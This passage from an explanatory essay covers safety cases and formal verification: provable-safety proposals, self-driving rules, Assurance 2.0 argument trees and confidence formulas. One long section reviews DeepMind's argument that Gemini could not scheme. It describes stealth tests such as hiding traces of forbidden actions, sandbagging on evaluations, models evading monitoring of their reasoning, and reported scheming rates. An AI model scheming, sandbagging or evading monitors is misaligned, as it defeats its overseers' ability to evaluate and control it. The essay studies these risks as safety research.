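Some researchers want to use proofs like these for AI systems far more powerful than a script-writing agent. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control such systems. Powerful AI would find the programs and proofs, and people would rely on simple, trusted checkers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a general framework with three parts: a model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the AI meets the specification according to the model. Proposed applications include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

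Critics reply that the physical world is too complicated to model well enough. A proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would need an accurate model of what the sequence does in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure a real body in enough detail to use it, and confirm that the synthesiser in the laboratory matches the one described in the proof.

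This objection is strong against any claim that a sequence is harmless, but much weaker against the claim that a synthesiser screens every order before filling it, because that claim is about the machine's software and needs no model of the human body. Proving it would rule out every case in which someone bypasses the screening through a software bug, though the screening could still fail to recognise a dangerous sequence. Software proofs, such as the no-crash proofs for open-source libraries, have already ruled out whole classes of failure in this way.

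Supporters also point out that engineers build reliable bridges using imperfect models, and that a proof could confirm a design follows the engineers' rules. But those rules are meant for designers who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that follows every rule and still falls down. A proof that a design follows the rules is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the design comes from an untrusted AI than when it comes from a well-meaning engineer.

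### Testing the reply on self-driving cars

The essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* applies the reply to a physical system. It proposes running the car's software on a verified operating-system kernel and using ordinary reliability engineering to estimate how often the sensors fail. A neural network would drive, but a simpler, verified program would block any action that broke a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

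One RSS rule concerns pedestrians. The car must always be able to accelerate for a short reaction time ρ, then brake, and still stay at least 50 cm away from them. If the car starts at speed v, accelerates at a and then brakes at b, the distance it covers before stopping is

> vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b)

For example, at 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 5 m/s², the car needs about 17.4 metres to stop. A verified program can ensure that the car never drives at this speed with a pedestrian less than 18 metres ahead, whatever the neural network outputs. But if ice reduces the braking to 1 m/s², the car needs about 66 metres and will hit a pedestrian standing 18 metres away. The proof is still correct, because it assumes braking of 5 m/s².

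The essay leaves such problems to traditional engineering analysis, in which engineers can estimate how often roads are icy and make the car assume weaker braking in winter. Perception is harder. In a comment on the essay, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich argues that safety in an open world is unprovable because nobody can guarantee that a car will recognise everything unfamiliar it may meet. The essay's author agrees in general but maintains that the narrower goal of a car that does not cause accidents is still achievable.

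Another commenter doubts that the verified program can work, because it might have to either restrict the car so much that it drives badly or allow actions that nobody can prove safe. In the terms of the admission theorem, the question is whether a checkable set exists that includes every manoeuvre the car needs and no dangerous ones. Such a set probably exists for keeping a safe distance, since the check is a short calculation. Nobody has shown that one exists for a junction with a broken traffic light and a police officer waving cars through.

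The example therefore supports the reply only for narrow claims. A proof can rule out tailgating as a cause of crashes, under stated assumptions about brakes and sensors, but it cannot show that the car will not crash.

### Reporting the substitute as the original

The most common mistake with a substitute property is to prove it and then report the original as proved. The self-driving essay made this mistake at first, stating that cars following the rules would "have" accidents only if their sensors were wrong. A commenter objected that RSS does not prove this, and the author changed "have" to "cause" and listed exceptions, such as lightning strikes and pedestrians who jump into the road. A car that follows every rule can still have an accident when a drunk driver runs into it. The author later added "[Modulo Assumptions]" to the title, after Dietterich suggested stating the assumptions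 explicitly and measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink them.

People often make the same mistake with the kernel verifier when they say that it guarantees the safety of kernel extensions. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) warns that verified programs can call kernel helper functions that bypass the verifier's guarantees. The verifier's approval supports a claim about the program's own instructions, but further evidence about the helpers is needed to claim that running the program cannot crash the kernel.

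Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* is a good model for reporting a limited proof. The company proved a theorem about part of Binder, a Linux driver that lets Android programs communicate, and its report lists the proof's limits under the heading "What this doesn't prove". The theorem covers the code that unpacks incoming data but not the full path of a transaction. The proof also assumes that a function for measuring the size of data works correctly, and it applies to a remodelled version of the code.

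A reviewer can look for this mistake by writing the original property next to the proved one and trying to describe an event that violates the first but not the second. The disk clean-up mentioned earlier is one such event for the backups. The proof does not rule out such an event, so the claim that it will not happen needs its own evidence.

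## Recording an unproven claim in a safety case

Sometimes the evidence for a claim does not exist. For example, the company may have proved that no approved script contains the deletion command but have no evidence that the disk clean-up leaves old backups alone. It still has to record the unproven claim in the safety case. A useful entry gives the exact claim, what the company has tried, what would settle the question, and which other claims depend on the answer. Safety engineers have several notations for this, which differ mainly in how missing evidence affects the rest of the argument.

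### Notations for an open claim

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a common way to draw a safety argument. It shows claims, which it calls goals, as boxes with arrows to the goals or evidence that support them. An author who has not yet argued for a goal draws a small hollow diamond under it to mark it as undeveloped. The diamond shows that support is missing but not why, so "The clean-up never deletes a backup" gets the same diamond whether nobody has looked into it or three engineers have tried and failed to establish it.

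GSN also has an extension for dialectic challenges, which are objections drawn into the diagram. A special arrow leads from the objection to whatever it disputes, and a large X marks a goal or link that the objection has refuted. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that GSN has no separate value for a claim that is neither established nor refuted, and that the GSN standard leaves experts to judge the effect on the rest of the argument.

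An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence in a claim. In 2011, Richard Hawkins and colleagues proposed discussing such gaps in a separate confidence argument, with labels on the main diagram to show where each gap applies. In the main argument of its safety case, the company might cite the manual as evidence that the clean-up does not delete backups. In the confidence argument, it would add that the manual describes an older version of the program and explain how much that matters. This keeps the main argument short, but someone who reads only the main argument can miss the problem.

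Eliminative argumentation starts from the opposite of the desired claim. The author lists reasons the claim might be false and tries to rule out each one. Bloomfield and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory this way. Their example is a newly installed electric light. The author begins with "the light is faulty" and rules out a bad bulb, a bad switch and bad wiring. This forces the author to look for problems, but the conclusion that the light works follows only if the list covers every possible fault, including a bad fuse.

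Bloomfield and Rushby set out the Assurance 2.0 method in their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The method treats an informal safety argument as an approximation to a deductive proof. The safety case itself records doubts and what its author did about them. Unlike GSN, Assurance 2.0 has fixed rules for how an open claim affects the claims that rely on it.

| Notation | How the author marks the gap | Effect on the claims above it |
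|---|---|---|
| GSN, undeveloped goal | A hollow diamond under the goal | None is automatic |
| GSN, dialectic challenge | An arrow from the objection to what it disputes | Experts decide |
| Assurance deficit | An entry in a separate confidence argument | The author explains how much the gap matters |
| Eliminative argumentation | A reason for doubt that nobody has ruled out | The claim stays open until the author rules it out |
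| Assurance 2.0 | A claim without support, or a defeater | Fixed rules make them unsupported |

### Working through an argument tree

A small Assurance 2.0 case for the script-writing agent might contain five claims:

- T: The agent's scripts will not destroy the backups.
  - D: No script deletes a backup.
    - D1: Only approved scripts can run.
    - D2: No approved script contains the deletion command.
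  - W: No script overwrites a backup.

Each step also has a sideclaim, a condition that makes the step valid. The step from D and W to T needs the sideclaim that deleting and overwriting are the only ways to destroy a backup. The step from D1 and D2 to D needs the sideclaim that no other command deletes a backup. For now, suppose the company has established both sideclaims.

The basic rule is that a claim is true if all its subclaims and its sideclaim are true, and is unsupported otherwise. The table shows the result in four situations.

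| Claim | The case is complete | D1 has no evidence yet | A check disproves D2 | A log disproves D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | true | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
| D | true | unsupported | unsupported | false |
| D1 | true | unsupported | true | not used |
| D2 | true | true | false | not used |
| W | true | true | true | true |

If the company has no evidence that only approved scripts can run, D1 is unsupported, and so are D and T. The evidence for D2 and W still stands, so the author can see where the work remains. But the value of T does not show how much work remains, because in a case with hundreds of claims, the top claim is "unsupported" whether one piece of evidence is missing or all of it is.

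If a check finds an approved script that contains the deletion command, D2 is false, but D is only unsupported. Concluding that D is false would be denying the antecedent, the mistake described earlier.

A log that shows a script deleting a backup is different because it refutes D itself. To record this, the author attaches an exact defeater, a claim that is the exact negation of another. Here the exact defeater is "Some script deletes a backup". A claim is true exactly when its exact defeater is false, so the defeater replaces any other argument for the claim. This is why the last column does not use D1 and D2.

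T is still unsupported rather than false in that column, although deleting a backup clearly destroys it. The rules don't depend on what the words mean, so the author has to add another exact defeater, "A script has destroyed a backup", to make T false. When Bloomfield and colleagues published these rules in 2024, their software could not yet handle false claims.

### Doubts that are not exact negations

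Most doubts are vaguer than that. A reviewer might attach the defeater "The clean-up command may also delete old backups" to the sideclaim that no other command deletes backups. The sideclaim immediately becomes unsupported, even if there is good evidence for it and nobody has investigated the doubt. It stays unsupported unless someone shows that the doubt is unfounded.

A claim can be unsupported because someone has confirmed a doubt about it or because a doubt is still unresolved. The defeater's value shows which. If the doubt is confirmed, the argument, and perhaps the system, has to change, whereas an open doubt needs more investigation. Under these rules, a frivolous objection blocks the case as much as a serious one until someone answers it.

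The rules count every assumption as true and every accepted doubt as false, on the understanding that the author has justified them in writing. An author could therefore easily cheat by relabeling D1 as an assumption, which would make T true without any new evidence. A reviewer should read the assumptions and accepted doubts before looking at the value of the top claim, just as someone checking a Lean proof looks at its list of axioms.

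### Refuting a doubt or accepting it

An author can finish a case with open doubts in two ways, by refuting them or by accepting them as residual.

The company could refute the doubt about the clean-up command by showing that the command has no permission to write to the backup disk. It could also show a flaw in the argument for the doubt, for instance that the reviewer had read the manual for a different program. Simply asserting that the command does not delete backups would add nothing. If the doubt is correct, the company can remove the command's access to the disk and then refute the doubt for the changed system. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend keeping refuted doubts in the case as commentary, because later readers may have the same doubts.

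Accepting a doubt means leaving it open and explaining why the risk is small enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, ask the safety case author to consider how likely accepting the doubt is to be a mistake and the worst that could happen if it is. They sort doubts into four classes by comparing this risk with a threshold.

| Class | Definition | Example | May it stay in a finished case? |
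|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt exceeds the threshold | The clean-up may delete every backup | No |
| Minor | One is below the threshold, but many together may exceed it | A static-analysis warning that a person has judged to be a false alarm | Only as part of a manageable group |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts that together stay below the threshold | Ten such warnings | Yes |
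| Negligible | Even many together stay below the threshold | Warnings about code style | Yes |

For static-analysis warnings that the tool could not resolve, Bloomfield and Rushby write that "10 might be OK, but not 100". Suppose, for illustration, that each warning has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hiding a serious fault and the company accepts a total chance of up to 1 in 500. Ten warnings add up to at most 1 in 1,000, which is within the limit, but a hundred could add up to 1 in 100, five times the limit.

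Even a small number of doubts can be unmanageable. Ariane 5 had only three unprotected variables, but one was enough to destroy the rocket. The engineers had accepted all three for the same reason, which held only for Ariane 4. When accepted doubts share a justification, a single mistake can make all of them dangerous at once.

None of this shows that the list of doubts is complete. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports, among other barriers, that analysts do not know how far to trust their own assessment, for instance because they have no rule for when to stop looking for defeaters. It also reports a lack of guidance and training. Assurance 2.0 is also far from standard practice. In a study of 19 practitioners cited in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), at most two named it as a way of gaining confidence.

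### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. Their paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, does not try to show that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro has good goals. It argues that the model lacks the abilities it would need to do severe harm:

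1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness, which is the ability to find out about its own circumstances and use what it learns.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.

The reasoning is valid because if harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it. DeepMind supports the first premise by comparing AI with employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to cause harm.

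For the second premise, DeepMind tested the model on five stealth tasks and eleven situational-awareness tasks, and it did poorly on most of them. In one stealth task, the model had to do something forbidden and then remove the traces. In most of the awareness tasks, it had to notice that it could not finish its work without changing a configuration file.

### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft.

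Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. Two then went through every step of the argument, taking one branch each and criticising each other's findings. The team also modelled the deployed system, looked for other routes to severe harm and weighed the test results. Finally, it wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case does not justify its conclusion.

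The reviewers' main counterexamples to the premise that severe harm requires top human-level stealth are two faulty software releases. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused losses that the reviewers put at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, a release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Neither company's staff had to deceive anyone, because ordinary controls failed to stop one bad change to an important system.

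Knight Capital is a weaker example than it seems, because its loss was below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The CrowdStrike incident meets that threshold, but it was an accident, whereas DeepMind's comparison is with people who intend sabotage. The incident shows that one ordinary-looking change can cause severe harm, but not that a saboteur could choose such a change and get it past review.

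The reviewers also mention the bank Société Générale, which is a closer match. In 2008 it lost €4.9 billion after a junior trader hid unauthorised bets behind fictitious trades. The trader needed some stealth, but probably less than the best human deceivers have.

If these examples show that "humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm" is false, the claim that an AI would need top human-level stealth becomes unsupported, and so does DeepMind's top claim. The top claim could still be true, and Barrett and colleagues say that their counter-cases do not try to show that severe harm will occur.

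They also describe harm that requires neither ability. An engineer gives a coding agent access to an important system, and the agent changes some settings. The automated checks pass and a reviewer approves the change, but the new settings later cause an outage that affects hospitals and payment processors. This example is relevant even though it involves no scheming, because DeepMind's top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned". The claim does not mention scheming, and the reviewers understood the broad wording to be intentional.

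Vague terms make a claim hard to refute, because its author can answer any counterexample by saying the claim doesn't cover it. DeepMind's paper gives no threshold for "severe harm" and no precise definition of "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness". "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. It is also unclear whether "AI model" includes the tools, memory and monitors around the model. The reviewers describe such a system as having eleven components, but DeepMind's tests cover only the language model.

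For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities these tasks measure, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in real use. Nine of the eleven awareness tasks involve the same trick with a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. A model could also fail these tasks because it is bad at using tools. In one of DeepMind's stealth tasks, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time, though the reviewers think this measures persuasion more than stealth.

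The review lists 20 unresolved defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already raised. DeepMind's ten mostly concern the quality of the tests and whether people would oversee an AI as closely as they would an employee. The ten the reviewers added mostly concern the scope of the claim and the difference between the tested model and the deployed system.

DeepMind called its defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers infer that it had accepted them as residual risks, but they found no estimate of those risks and no reason for accepting them. At least one looks significant, because a model might sandbag, meaning that it deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging could invalidate both sets of tests at once, which would weaken the apparent safety margin DeepMind's argument gets from needing only one of the two abilities to be missing.

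Some of the other doubts are easy to address. DeepMind worried that, to save money, companies might oversee AI systems less strictly than they oversee people. The reviewers suggest limiting the claim to a specific environment with specific oversight, so that the case no longer applies if that oversight is missing. This is a restricted claim of the kind described in the previous section.

In their review of DeepMind's safety case, Barrett and colleagues call the tests thoughtful and commend DeepMind for publishing them. They think arguing from inability was sensible because it avoids the harder problem of proving that a model is aligned. They also found the case more open about its structure and possible defeaters than most public safety justifications for AI models, and they attribute its shortcomings to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind.

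Their verdict also depends on what the case was for. They judged it as support for a deployment decision, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or had published it only as research. A research paper can reasonably end with a list of open problems, but a deployment case has to resolve or justify them. By that standard, DeepMind's top claim is unsupported.

The review is better evidence for the value of outside scrutiny than for the value of Assurance 2.0. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create the method, and no other team reviewed the same case without it. The six reviewers noticed many of the problems when they first read the case, before the structured analysis began. The analysis also left some of their early concerns undeveloped, including the point that DeepMind considers whether the model can scheme but not whether it tends to.

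### What DeepMind has done since

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses some of the same problems, but it came out ten days before the date on the review, so it is not a reply. It defines a capability level for stealth and situational awareness at which, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Stealth now means the ability to get around basic oversight, a much lower threshold than top human-level stealth.

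Once a model reaches that level, Google will periodically assess the residual risk, including from high-risk internal use. It requires a safety case only at higher levels, which it calls critical. A model with some ability to scheme could therefore go into use without a safety case, as long as Google judges the residual risk acceptable.

*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that, in later tests, Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the auditing system tried to provoke them. Gemini 3 models also showed more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5. DeepMind's safety case was meant to hold even for a misaligned model, so these results do not contradict it, but they make it depend more on the claim that the model could not scheme successfully.

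That claim can also expire quickly. DeepMind limited its case to the model's immediate successors within four months. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers have commercial reasons to improve the underlying abilities, because a model that understands its situation and plans well is more useful. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes that Google's newer model is much better at recognising tests and can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when motivated to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. An author who relies on inability should therefore state which test results or changes to the model would invalidate the case.

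### Do safety cases work?

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe instead, and the reviewers of DeepMind's case did this.

There is also little evidence that safety cases improve safety. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, found that the main study of this question relies on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners describe their own work. They call reports of successful projects "little more than detailed anecdotes". A safety case also costs money that could pay for other safety work, and some critics think detailed standards for each industry would be a better investment.

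Habli and colleagues work on safety cases, so their admission that evidence is lacking carries some weight. They argue that this lack does not show that safety cases fail, and that most safety activities have the same gap. Companies rarely share their cases or data, and the research takes a lot of time and money. They think the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and in which circumstances. They propose answering it by comparing rival explanations, including unflattering ones, of how writing a safety case changes what engineers do.

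They also reject some criticisms, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but that criticism seems to fit many safety cases for AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers tend to test a finished model and call it safe because they found nothing wrong. In aerospace, they say, a system is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and not merely because the test aircraft did not crash.

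The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that safety cases harm how developers think, and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that this is a criticism of "paper safety", in which the document is used only to approve a decision already made. They say a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks from the start of development.

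This defends safety cases well as they should be, but Greenblatt worries about what developers will actually produce. DeepMind's case partly supports both sides. Writing the argument down exposed ten doubts and let outsiders find more, but DeepMind left its own doubts open without explaining why they were acceptable.

Defenders of Assurance 2.0 address confirmation bias more specifically by making the search for defeaters part of the author's job. Some AI researchers go further and want reviewers to read a separate "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, whose inventors meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them.

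That history does not rule out using both. The counter-cases in the DeepMind review accompanied a safety case and challenged parts of the argument that its conclusion depended on. It is unknown whether they found more than careful reading would have. One way to find out would be to plant errors in a safety case, have some teams write counter-cases while others only read it, and compare how many errors each group catches.

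## Estimating confidence in the argument

A complete safety case can still leave some doubt, because the tests may have missed a fault or an expert may have misjudged an assumption. Some assessors express their confidence in the case as a probability that its top claim is true. They estimate their confidence in each piece of evidence, then combine the estimates step by step up to the top claim.

### A probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

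The claim "the agent's scripts delete a backup less than once in 10,000 uses" gives a probability about the system's behavior. An assessor's 95% confidence in that claim describes how well the evidence and argument support it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett et al.) compares this confidence to the reliability of a weather forecaster who is right 19 times out of 20 when predicting sun.

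Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that connects the two. Let p be the probability that the argument is correct. Then the overall risk is

> R = p × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − p) × (risk if it is not)

Suppose the company is 95% confident that scripts delete a backup once in 10,000 uses, and thinks the rate would be once in 100 if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000. Most of that comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. Claiming one deletion in a million uses, with the same confidence, would reduce the estimated risk only to about 5 in 10,000, so the company would do better to strengthen the argument.

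A developer can often be more confident in a weaker claim. For example, it is hard to be 95% confident that a system poses no cyber risk, but a stated limit on the probability of serious harm may be much easier to support.

### Confidence in a piece of evidence

The calculation starts with P(C | E), the probability of a claim C given the evidence E. This probability can be high even if the evidence is very weak. Suppose an assessor is already 90% sure that no approved script contains the deletion command. If a check always passes when the claim is true but also passes 80% of the time when it is false, a pass raises the assessor's confidence to only 92%. If the check passes only 5% of the time when the claim is false, a pass raises it to 99%.

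Bloomfield and Rushby therefore compare P(E | C) with P(E | not C) before accepting the evidence and using P(C | E) in the calculation. The ratio is 1.25 for the weak check and 20 for the strong one. All these numbers are subjective estimates, preferably ones that several assessors have agreed on.

### Formulas for combining confidence

If a claim has three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the corresponding doubts (one minus the confidence) are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby list several ways to combine such numbers, and the resulting confidence in the claim ranges from 0.55 to 0.997.

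| Method | Calculation | Result | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 0.55 | Every subclaim is needed, and nobody knows how they depend on each other |
| Product | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 | Every subclaim is needed, and they are independent |
| Sequential steps | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 | Each step relies on the success of the steps before it |
| Average | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.85 | The subclaims cover separate situations of equal importance |
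| Weighted average | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 0.865 | The subclaims cover separate situations of unequal importance |
| Strongest subclaim | Largest of the three | 0.90 | The subclaims address the same doubts, so the weaker ones add nothing |
| Diverse evidence | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.997 | The subclaims support the same conclusion in independent ways |

In the row for sequential steps, 0.89 is the confidence in the second step if the first succeeds, and 0.95 is the confidence in the third if both earlier steps succeed.

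Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the sum of doubts and the product for every step, because a logically sound argument needs all its subclaims to be true. They no longer recommend either for general use. With both methods, confidence shrinks at each level, so confidence in the top claim of a large case is always very low, and the shape of the argument makes little difference. A more thorough case can also score worse, because each additional claim adds some doubt.

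The newer formulas depend on why the argument has several subclaims. For example, an engineer might use both testing and static analysis to show that a program contains no unreachable code. If testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%, the doubts are 5% and 10%. If the two methods fail independently, the chance that both have missed a problem is 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence.

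Independence matters more when the individual confidences are low. For two subclaims with 49% confidence each, the diverse-evidence formula gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% (if the subclaims address exactly the same doubts) to 98% (if they address entirely different ones).

The weighted average suits an argument that divides the possible situations into separate groups. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, one hazard alone accounts for 60% of the risk, another alone for 30%, and everything else, including both hazards together, for 10%. With confidences of 90%, 95% and 80% for these groups, the combined confidence is 90.5%.

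At each step, the assessor also multiplies the result by the confidence in the sideclaim, the condition that makes the step valid. This can be too pessimistic. If the engineer is only 90% confident that testing and static analysis are independent, the 99.5% falls to about 90%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone, even though static analysis cannot have made the test results worse. If the methods are not independent, the engineer still has the 95% from testing, so a fairer calculation is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Simple multiplication makes sense only if there would be no reason to believe the conclusion when the sideclaim is false.

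### Withdrawing a dangerous AI system in time

Barrett and the co-authors applied the older rules to part of a safety case about the use of AI for cyberattacks. In this part, the developer argues that if a new kind of AI-enabled attack appeared, it would take the system offline within seven days. This requires three steps:

1. Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
2. The developer updates the safety case within five days of the detection.
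3. The developer takes the system offline within one day of learning that the top claim is false.

Multiplying illustrative confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% gives about 22%. The sum-of-doubts method gives zero confidence, because the doubts add up to more than 100%. Bloomfield and Rushby later concluded that the product is exactly right in this example, because the definition of each later step assumes that the earlier ones have succeeded. Their newer formulas therefore do not justify higher confidence in the claim.

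Since the inputs are illustrative, the 22% is not an estimate for any real developer. The more important result is that an assessor must be very confident in every component to be confident in the conclusion. This part of the case has seven components: three pieces of evidence, a sideclaim for each, and a sideclaim that the three steps follow one another without delay. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, an assessor would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With a hundred components, the assessor would need about 99.95% confidence in each.

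Barrett et al. doubt that assessors could justify 99.3% confidence in claims about the future, such as whether executives would follow an expensive shutdown procedure. The required confidence might be lower for an argument that can use diverse evidence, but not for a process that fails if any step fails.

The same calculation can still help the developer set priorities. In the team's example, overall confidence was 17% when they also included 80% confidence that there would be no delays. Answering the main doubt about detection raised it to 25%, while answering a doubt about whether staff would follow the shutdown procedure under pressure raised it to only 20%. If both took the same effort, the developer should start with detection.

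### Language models as a panel of experts

Barrett's team also tried using language models to supply the starting probabilities. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. The panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model now well out of date, in 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The rounds ended when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The team gave more weight in the final answer to copies whose estimates had changed less between rounds.

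The team tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's human forecasts, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened, even though the humans could use months of news that the model had never seen.

The panel then estimated how likely eight doubts about the cyber safety case were to prove justified. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, which gives a developer little help in choosing between those doubts. The panel gave the eighth doubt, that a model might scheme to get around its training, a 19% chance of being justified. Repeating the process ten times changed the answers only slightly.

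Repeatable answers can still be wrong, and fifty copies of one model are much less informative than fifty independent experts because they share the same training data and blind spots. Giving more weight to steady estimates also gives more weight to a copy that ignores good objections. People can check the panel's record on forecasting questions because the answers eventually become known, but nobody has a comparable record for doubts about safety cases. A newer model would probably forecast better, but that wouldn't solve this problem. Barrett's team suggests combining models with human experts, who can add recent information and specialist knowledge.

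### Separating no evidence from evidence against

A confidence of 50% can mean that nobody has investigated a claim, or that plenty of evidence points in both directions. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Dempster introduced in 1967 and Shafer extended in 1976, distinguishes these cases by letting an assessor leave part of their belief uncommitted. According to *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Hoang and Kaâniche, 2015), the theory's supporters value this explicit measure of missing knowledge.

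A common version uses three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use subjective logic, a related theory that calculates these numbers from r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it:

> belief = r / (r + s + 2)
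> disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
> uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The single probability in the last column is the belief plus half the uncertainty.

| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Single probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Four pieces for, four against | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Eight pieces against | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

This resembles the difference between "unsupported" and "false" in Assurance 2.0. But the formulas are a poor fit for a claim that something never happens. Given eight clean tests and one deleted backup, they would assign a belief of 0.73 to the claim that scripts never delete backups, even though the deletion proves the claim false.

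The numbers also lose their meaning if assessors count the wrong things as evidence. In an example from *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018), ruling out 20 more doubts raises belief from 0.40 to 0.73 and lowers disbelief from 0.56 to 0.24, while uncertainty stays at 0.03. These figures fit the formulas above if every doubt not yet ruled out counts as evidence against the claim. But an unexamined doubt is a gap in knowledge, so it should count as uncertainty.

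Combining sources that disagree is harder. Dempster's original rule discards the contradictory combinations and scales up the rest. Suppose one expert has 0.9 belief in a claim and 0.1 uncertainty, and another has 0.9 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty. The rule gives about 0.47 belief, 0.47 disbelief and 0.05 uncertainty, so the combined uncertainty is lower than either expert's even though they contradict each other. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules but have not agreed on one. Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods may be reasonable for weighing evidence but unsuitable for the logical steps above it, and they handle evidence against a claim through defeaters instead.

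### Bayesian networks for claims that depend on each other

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain statements, with arrows showing which statements depend on others. Each statement has a table that gives its probability for every combination of true and false among the statements it depends on. Software can then calculate how evidence about one statement changes the probabilities of the others.

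Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a program that has passed its tests. The developers write the program from a specification, and they use the same specification to build the test oracle, which decides whether each test result is correct. If the specification is wrong, the program may do the wrong thing and the oracle may accept it. The example uses these probabilities:

- The specification is correct with probability 99%.
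- The program is correct with probability 99% if the specification is, and 50% otherwise.
- The oracle is correct with probability 95% if the specification is, and 2% otherwise.
- A faulty program passes the tests with probability 5% if the oracle is correct, and 30% otherwise.

With these numbers, a faulty program has about a 14% chance of passing. Treating the program and the oracle as independent would give about 6%, because it ignores that a faulty program often indicates a faulty specification, and so a faulty oracle. Bloomfield and Rushby print 33%, which these inputs cannot produce, since a faulty program never has more than a 30% chance of passing. Errors like this are easy to overlook when software does the arithmetic.

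Bloomfield and Rushby say they chose the inputs arbitrarily, and they care more about what the network reveals. The original argument assumed that the oracle was correct, but the network shows that it is a weak point. They recommend building such a network only for steps with complicated dependencies. Software cannot derive the network from the safety case, because the case does not record those dependencies.

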